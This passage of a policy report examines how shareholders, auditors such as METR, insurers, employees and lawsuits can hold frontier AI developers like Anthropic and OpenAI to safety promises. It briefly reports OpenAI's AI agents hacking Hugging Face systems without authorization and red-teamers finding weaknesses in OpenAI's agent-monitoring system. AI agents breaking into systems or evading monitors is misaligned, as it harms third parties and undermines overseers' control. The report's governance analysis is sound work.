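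The higher returns are weak evidence that engagement made companies more valuable, because the investor chose its own targets and decided what counted as success, and companies that were already improving may have found it easier to agree. Even if engagement did make them more valuable, the investor's requests were ones that could earn back their cost. Delaying a profitable model for months would probably lower a developer's share price.

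In *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* (2023), Davidson Heath and colleagues found that funds advertising themselves as socially responsible had little effect on pollution, workplace safety, board diversity or employee satisfaction at the companies they owned shares in. The funds picked companies that already did well on these measures. When an outside event sent more money to such funds, the companies they held did not behave significantly better, and the funds made little use of shareholder proposals. This is consistent with the success rate in *Active Ownership*, because the investor in that study asked companies for changes. Together the two studies suggest that socially responsible investing achieves little unless the investor also presses companies for specific changes.

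*Exit versus Voice* (Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, 2022) uses a theoretical model to compare voting shares with selling them. If most investors care even slightly about the harm a company does to others, voting leads to the best outcome for society. Selling does so only if everyone cares a great deal. If most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, but neither usually achieves the best outcome.

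A small shareholder loses very little by voting for a safety measure that could do a lot of good. Suppose a measure would cost a company $1 billion and spare other people $3 billion in harm. If it passed, an investor with a millionth of the shares would lose $1,000, and everyone else together, including the other shareholders, would gain about $2 billion. The investor should vote for it even if a dollar to a stranger matters only a millionth as much to them as a dollar of their own. If the investor sells instead, someone who doesn't care about the harm can buy the shares, and the company carries on as before.

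Broccardo and her co-authors assume that investors can vote on the decision and that the majority wins. Dual-class shares instead give the decision to the founder, who would lose the most money from caution, rather than to the investors who would lose the least. A founder who owned a tenth of the same company would lose $100 million, and would have to value a stranger's dollar at about five cents to support the measure.

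Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen also find, in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, that selling shares has little effect on a company's cost of capital. When some investors avoid a company, its share price falls and it has to offer higher returns to raise money, but other investors buy the cheaper shares, which limits the effect. They calculate that investors with more than 80% of all investable wealth would have to avoid a company's shares to raise its cost of capital by one percentage point. Selling shares in a frontier developer would therefore hardly slow it down while others want to buy them.

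### Who controls the frontier developers

The largest investors in a frontier developer are often its suppliers. Much of the private money behind Anthropic and OpenAI came from cloud and chip companies that also sell them computing power. Anthropic alone had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in October 2025. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after Anthropic's listing in November 2026, according to Zinner.

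Suppliers that own shares in a developer earn money when it trains larger models, so a slowdown would reduce both their sales and the value of their shares. Google also competes with Anthropic. The suppliers' new shares in Anthropic carry no general vote, but their contracts govern when the company can draw financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

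| Company | Who chooses most of the directors | Could other investors outvote them? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | Two founders, with 52.7% of votes | No |
| Meta | One founder, with about 60.8% of votes | No |
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation, which owns 26% | No |
| Anthropic | A trust, which elects four of seven directors | No |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Shareholders, with one vote per share | Yes |

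Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pursue a public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors can therefore turn down profit for the sake of safety without breaching their duty to shareholders.

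The law mostly permits caution rather than requiring it. In *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, Marquis (2025) criticizes Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, for not requiring public benefit corporations to set measurable goals or publish their reports on the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce these corporations' duty to balance profit against the public benefit, and most people whom AI might harm own no shares. Marquis would require specific goals with deadlines, independent audits and an ethics officer with the power to halt a product.

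Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The seven founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the general vote, which lets them elect the three directors the trust does not elect. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier says in Stokel-Walker (2026), *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that he has not seen an explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

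Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee of its non-profit foundation can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair sits only on the foundation's board, but many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the commercial company's board, so they would be stopping a product they are responsible for selling.

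### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion from the public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and more from a private sale to suppliers.

Anthropic's listing reduced investors' formal power over the company. Before it, investors with voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Now the founders' special share outvotes all the ordinary shares, so a founder's candidate would win by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every other investor voted against them.

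Investors gained the right to accurate information. Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a prospectus with the SEC. If the prospectus contains a false or misleading statement about something a reasonable investor would consider important, people who bought shares in the offering can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. For most later statements, investors have to prove that the company lied or was reckless.

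Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the point at which AI helps to double the pace of its progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares what three versions of the prospectus told investors about it:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
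- On 2 November, it added that it had in fact missed such an acceleration in the past. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public learned from a document written for people buying Anthropic's shares that the company had crossed one of its own danger thresholds. None of the scorecards or voluntary commitments had produced a disclosure like this, and the threat of lawsuits is a likely reason the company made it.

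An investor would still struggle to prove the disclosure false, because Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected. Meeting the threshold also commits the company to fairly little, because the stricter measures in its safety policy have been mostly recommendations since February.

The case against Vale, a Brazilian mining company, shows how securities law can apply to safety promises. In January 2019 one of Vale's dams collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC sued the company for misleading investors about the safety of its dams, partly in its sustainability reports, and Vale paid $55.9 million to settle in 2023. An AI developer could face the same kind of case over a safety framework that investors rely on. Securities law may be easier to use here than consumer-protection law, because investors have more reason than chatbot users to care whether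 a company is near a danger threshold.

The law has three weaknesses as a tool for enforcing safety promises. First, it punishes misleading statements, so a company can protect itself by promising less or warning about more. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such a warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that they were misled. Second, investors who sue must have lost money. If a developer secretly cut its safety tests and its share price rose, they would have nothing to claim until the truth came out and the price fell. Third, any compensation goes to shareholders rather than to the people the company harmed.

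Delaware law also lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose. They need at least 2% of the shares if the company is private, but $2 million worth is enough once it is listed. A pension fund could easily own that much of Anthropic after a listing. However, courts defer heavily to directors who made an informed decision and had no personal interest in it.

### Would investors want slower development?

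Investors may use any influence they have to push for faster development. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, pressure from investors helped bring him back. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns, so investors were not overruling a safety decision. But they showed that they could help overturn a decision the board had the legal right to make.

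Anthropic's investors also have financial reasons to want growth. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a year's revenue would be $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion in contractual commitments that Zinner says fall due in the year after September. The money from the listing gives Anthropic time, but the company can't slow its sales for long without raising more money.

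On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Pausing general release is a smaller sacrifice than pausing training, and it is too early to know how long this pause will last. Shareholders who disliked the pause could not have outvoted the founders. The company's structure prevents investors from demanding either caution or speed, so the outcome depends on what the founders and trustees want.

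The usual reply to the objection about returns is that large investors hold shares in companies across the whole economy, so if one company profits by harming others, a diversified fund gains on one holding and loses on the rest. In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho make a related point for the Norwegian fund, warning that AI may bring severe risks to the companies the fund invests in and to people affected by their activities.

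Suppose faster development would add $100 billion to a developer's value but create a 1% chance of a disaster that cuts the value of the world's listed shares by 20%. If those shares are worth $100 trillion, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.2 × $100 trillion, or $200 billion. A fund that owns 1.5% of the developer and 1.5% of all listed shares would gain $1.5 billion from faster development but have an expected loss of $3 billion, so it should prefer the slower course. A founder whose wealth is all in the developer could still gain from the faster one. The fund would also gain from it if the chance of disaster were below 0.5%, and nobody can estimate that chance with much confidence.

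Diversified investors have another reason to dislike a race. If Google takes customers from Anthropic by releasing a model early, a fund that owns both gains little but bears the extra risk from both companies. In the race models, shared ownership is like reducing the teams' enmity.

Asset managers earn fees based on the value of what they manage, and clients compare them with competitors every year. AI companies have driven much of the stock market's growth, so a manager who slowed them down could lose clients long before any disaster was avoided. Investors who act together also take a legal risk. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of breaking antitrust law by using their shareholdings to make coal companies cut production. A joint request that AI developers slow down could invite a similar claim. The argument from diversification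 correctly describes investors' long-term interests, but there is little sign yet that they vote accordingly.

### New American limits on shareholders

American regulators have also made it harder for shareholders to press companies. In February 2025 the SEC's staff warned that investors with more than 5% of a company could face stricter disclosure rules if they made their votes for directors conditional on the company changing its policies. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they studied the guidance.

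That November the staff stopped reviewing most companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot. Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951. The change seems to have mattered at Amazon, where four of the twelve proposals the company tried to exclude in 2025 still went to a vote, but none of the seven it tried to exclude in 2026 did. Meta did not try to exclude any.

On 16 September 2026 the SEC went further and proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, the federal rule that gives shareholders access to the ballot. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (SEC, 2026) would leave that access to state law and each company's own documents. It would also let management use other shareholders' proxies to vote against more of the proposals raised at the meeting itself, unless those shareholders opt out. In December, opponents were still preparing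 to lobby Congress against the change (McRitchie, *Lobby Day*, 2026).

State law may be much more restrictive. Texas lets listed companies limit proposals to investors with at least 3% of the shares or $1 million worth, and ExxonMobil and Dell both won shareholders' approval to reincorporate there in 2026, according to Alliance Advisors' *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026). The Norwegian fund could easily meet the $1 million threshold, but large institutions mostly vote on proposals that others file. At Alphabet in 2026, the sponsors were small religious, labour and ethical investors and conservative campaign groups, some of which might not own enough shares to meet the Texas threshold.

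The current federal rule requires shareholders to hold $25,000 of a company's shares for at least a year, or a smaller amount for longer, before filing a proposal. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares at its listing therefore cannot file one until November 2027, and the rule may no longer exist by then.

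## What auditors, insurers, employees and civil society can change

People who own no shares in an AI developer can also put pressure on it. Auditors can check its claims, insurers can charge it more for carelessness, employees can speak out or leave, and campaigners can sue. But all of them depend on something they do not control, such as the developer's permission or a law that lets them act.

### What makes an audit independent

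In an independent audit, an outside body checks a company's safety controls and reaches its own conclusion. The auditor's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, who sets the scope of its work, and what it may see and publish.

Accounting shows why it matters how auditors are paid. In 2000 the firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting for it. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit, and set up a public board to inspect auditors.

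An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when a company no longer chooses its auditor. The law there required factories to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, assigned auditors at random to about half of 473 factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and their factories went on to pollute less. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which change mattered most. The factories also had reason to fear an honest report, because the state regulator could close them.

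Under the 2026 accord, each AI company appoints its own assessor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An assessor could accept a narrow scope, or review controls it had helped design, and the company would still have kept its promise. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships and outside review of their work. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business from such requirements. Her objection is still correct, since anyone can see that the accord lacks these definitions.

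Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, doubts that anyone can yet audit the most serious risks the way accountants audit a company's books. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make standard claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Qualified auditors could already check whether a company restricts access to its model weights. But a certificate that a model is safe would mostly record the auditor's opinion, and other experts would need to see the evidence behind it.

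### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows that a well-placed outsider can learn a lot about an AI company, though the public may see little of it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any speedup came from AI helping with the research.

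| | What independence requires | What METR had at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | The company cannot pick a lenient assessor or dismiss a critical one | Anthropic invited METR and can end the arrangement |
| Pay | No money or shares from the company | No payment, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| Scope | The assessor decides what to examine | METR controlled its methods, but Anthropic dropped one planned check |
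| Access | Records, staff and models | Internal data and about fifteen interviews, but no trial of unreleased models |
| Publication | The company cannot suppress findings | METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, and METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Part of the evidence was a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Amodei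 called for slower progress across the industry while METR was working on its estimate.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of progress, and found that the public report understated the acceleration.

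*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just below twofold and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement matched the company's best estimate but left out the most important uncertainty, and only someone with both versions could have noticed the omission.

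Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. METR may have influenced the announcement, but Anthropic had warned investors before the findings came out that it might meet the threshold.

The public cannot check the main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might slow the company down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

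McCandlish has a point, because publishing a recipe for faster progress would intensify the race. But that does not justify withholding the evidence from a government agency that can keep it confidential. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. OpenAI's disputed promise of 20% of its computing power for alignment shows why such a check would be useful, since outsiders otherwise have to rely on leaks.

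*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and has indirectly received money from a foundation whose main donors invest in Anthropic. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks, but an AI company can send its evaluators away, which a bank cannot do with its supervisors.

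The lack of any legal right to stay is the most serious of these weaknesses, and METR notes that criticising the redactions could affect its future access. Whether METR is too close to Anthropic is harder to judge. It published an unwelcome finding two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, which an evaluator under the company's control probably would not have done, but nobody knows what an evaluator with weaker ties to the company would have found. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work.

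In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic agrees that evaluators should own none of its shares and should not depend on it financially. It also names the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. In December 2025, the two companies had announced a partnership under which Accenture helps its clients adopt Anthropic's models. Desai wants assessors to disclose this kind of commercial relationship.

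Evaluators have also found problems that companies could fix. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but judged the evidence inadequate. It found, for example, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and it expected the company to revise the report. In another exercise, described in METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, though METR has not verified this.

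### Why insurers cover small AI losses and avoid large ones

An insurer can encourage safety by charging careful companies less, requiring inspections or refusing to cover certain harms. Suppose a developer has a 4% chance each year of facing a $500 million claim. An insurer needs to charge at least $20 million a year to break even. If better monitoring halves the chance, the premium can fall to $10 million, so the developer gains from any monitoring that costs less than $10 million a year. But Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $185 million a day, so a discount of this size would hardly affect when it releases a model.

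Insurance also depends on liability law, because a company that nobody can successfully sue has little reason to buy cover.

New AI insurance appeared in 2025, mostly for ordinary business losses. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling policies through the Lloyd's of London market that pay out when an AI tool performs worse than expected. In July the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched a safety standard for AI agents, with audits and insurance attached. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced in February 2026 that it had insured its voice agents after they passed AIUC's tests. ElevenLabs accepted outside tests to get insurance, but it does not train the most capable general-purpose models. Desai reports that AIUC and the American accountants' institute have since announced a joint audit with new tests every quarter.

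Other insurers were moving away from covering AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, although AIG had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Such exclusions could improve safety indirectly if business customers respond by demanding stronger guarantees from developers.

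Frontier developers have found it hard to buy enough insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although the newspaper's sources disagreed about the amount. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle future claims.

Very large losses are hard to insure because they are too rare to show how likely they are. If five developers work for three years without a catastrophe, insurers have 15 developer-years of experience. With 95% confidence, that record rules out only a yearly risk above about 18% for each developer. It is consistent with a yearly risk of either 0.1% or 10%, but the break-even annual premium for a $100 billion loss would be $100 million at 0.1% and $10 billion at 10%.

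AI losses may also happen at the same time. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are unrelated, an insurer covering all of them can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never face more than 25. If all 1,000 use the same model and a single fault causes every loss, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer gets no claims in most years and a $1 billion bill in about one year out of a hundred, which would bankrupt a small insurer.

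Developers have little reason to insure against such losses, since their owners can lose no more than the company is worth in a disaster. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. A developer would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money, and insurers would have more frequent claims to base their prices on. The Hugging Face attack, which did limited damage, is the kind of accident he has in mind.

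Legislators could also require developers to carry insurance, with the government covering part of the largest losses. Congress did something similar for terrorism after insurers began to exclude it following the attacks of September 2001. A 2002 law required insurers to offer terrorism cover and committed the government to paying part of any very large loss. For AI, such a guarantee would encourage risk-taking unless developers with weaker controls had to pay more for it.

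### Employees

Employees often learn of a problem before outsiders do, and developers cannot easily replace their best researchers. But companies can easily ignore a warning that stays internal. Two OpenAI employees complained about monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, but their complaints seem to have changed little. Leike's resignation publicized his team's shortage of computing power but did not get the team any more of it.

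Mass protests by employees have sometimes changed company decisions. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Employees achieved this without a law, but they had no way to hold Google to the promise, which it dropped in February 2025.

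Employees can also use this power against oversight. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. Many may have believed the directors had acted badly, but employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal at risk. Employees who own shares have some of the same reasons as other investors to want fast growth.

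The threat of losing shares can also keep former employees quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. After the news site Vox published the terms, OpenAI withdrew them and released former employees from the promise. In June, 13 current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter whose requests included an anonymous way to report risks. Fifteen months later, SB 53 required large developers to provide one.

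SB 53 also forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices a problem may not qualify. The danger must also meet the law's threshold for a catastrophe. An employee who warned of weak monitoring before the Hugging Face attack might have struggled to show that it did. In Europe, the AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025, and legal protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began in August 2026.

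American securities law goes further by paying for information. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC can give the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money. This would give someone at Anthropic a financial reason to report a misleading prospectus, but not necessarily to report a dangerous model.

The largest recent protest is *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier developers addressed to the US government in July 2026. They asked for help in gaining time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. Two months later, Amodei called for slower progress in an essay with a similar title, so the statement may have made it easier for executives to speak out. But the government has set no limit on the speed of development, and METR found that Anthropic was accelerating in the months after the statement.

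### Lawsuits and campaigns

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, pay compensation or stop what it is doing. On 29 September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

LASST relies on two Californian laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). One forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission, or causing someone else to. The other, in effect since January 2026, bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The second law removes OpenAI's most obvious defence, but LASST may still find it hard to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, since the company did not identify its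 own models as the attackers until after the break-in. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST wants a court order to prevent further hacking by OpenAI's agents. Such an order could achieve more than compensation because OpenAI would face penalties for ignoring it. It would also give a non-profit some influence over how a frontier developer tests its models, which no pledge has done.

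On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit over the attack. He accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous technology without enough safeguards and calls the attack one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out" the company (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). Other developers have had similar incidents, so this objection has some basis, but it is no defence to the accusation. LASST sued seven weeks before the state did, but California might well have acted anyway, since 15 other attorneys general had already written to OpenAI in August.

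Lawsuits can change a product. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, which offers conversations with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. More families sued, and regulators began asking questions. In November 2025, more than a year and a half after the boy's death, the company stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

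A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, can be expensive for a developer. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. The authors were in a strong position because copyright law lets a court award up to $150,000 for each work without proof of financial loss. No law sets damages for exposing the public to a dangerous test, so people who were put at risk but not harmed would usually have no claim.

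Campaigners without a legal claim have to persuade someone who has power. More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training, but no developer paused. A more successful campaign began in April 2025, when former employees, academics and non-profits asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep OpenAI's business under its non-profit's control. In May OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control, and credited discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The final agreement that October confirmed that the foundation's safety committee could halt a release. This campaign had an important advantage because the attorneys general could have blocked the restructuring, while nobody who received the pause letter could force developers to stop.

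In 2026 critics of the industry wrote several letters at about the same time. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four of them. Pielemeier wrote it for the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, academics and campaigners that he directs and that helped to organise one of the four letters.

| Letter | Signatories | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | 1,386 employees of frontier developers | Competition leaves too little time for safety, so the US government should help |
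| *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, September | Over 200 academics, campaigners and evaluators | Outside evaluators need standard conditions that someone enforces |
| *Trust Needs Evidence*, October | 141 academics, campaigners, officials and company staff | Evaluations should be comparable between countries |
| *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, October | 84 academics, campaigners and technical experts, mostly from outside the West | Rapid development worsens inequality, and oversight should protect human rights |

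All four groups want independent oversight of AI companies, and all but the employees emphasise shared standards. But the groups have different ideas about what to check first. Few people signed more than one letter, and Pielemeier sees a serious lack of coordination.

### Ranking the forms of pressure

The table ranks the five forms of pressure by how much they could do about a broken safety promise, starting with the strongest.

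| | Can it reveal a breach? | Can it raise the cost? | Can it stop a release? | What needs a law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lawsuits | Yes, through internal documents, but often years later | Yes | Possibly, by court order | All of it |
| 2. Auditors and evaluators | Yes, sometimes before release | A little, through bad publicity | No | Access that the company cannot withdraw, and any power to stop a release |
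| 3. Employees | Yes, often before anyone else | Yes, if many threaten to leave | Only if enough of them refuse to work | Protection from dismissal |
| 4. Insurers | Rarely, because inspections are private | Yes, for ordinary losses | No, unless the law makes insurance compulsory | Liability for harm, and cover for the largest losses |
| 5. Campaigns and open letters | Only by publicising what others find | A little | Only by persuading an official who can | Nothing, but an official may need one to act |

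Lawsuits come first because a court can compel a developer to act, but they are also the slowest. If a company plans to release a dangerous model next month, an employee or an embedded evaluator is much more likely to notice the problem in time. They can do little more than warn people, so their warnings matter most when a regulator or court can act on them quickly.

A law can also strengthen existing pressure without creating a new regulator. Illinois now requires large developers to have independent audits, so a company there cannot drop a critical auditor and go without one. But if the company can still choose the replacement, the new auditor will know why the last one was dropped and may be less willing to criticize.
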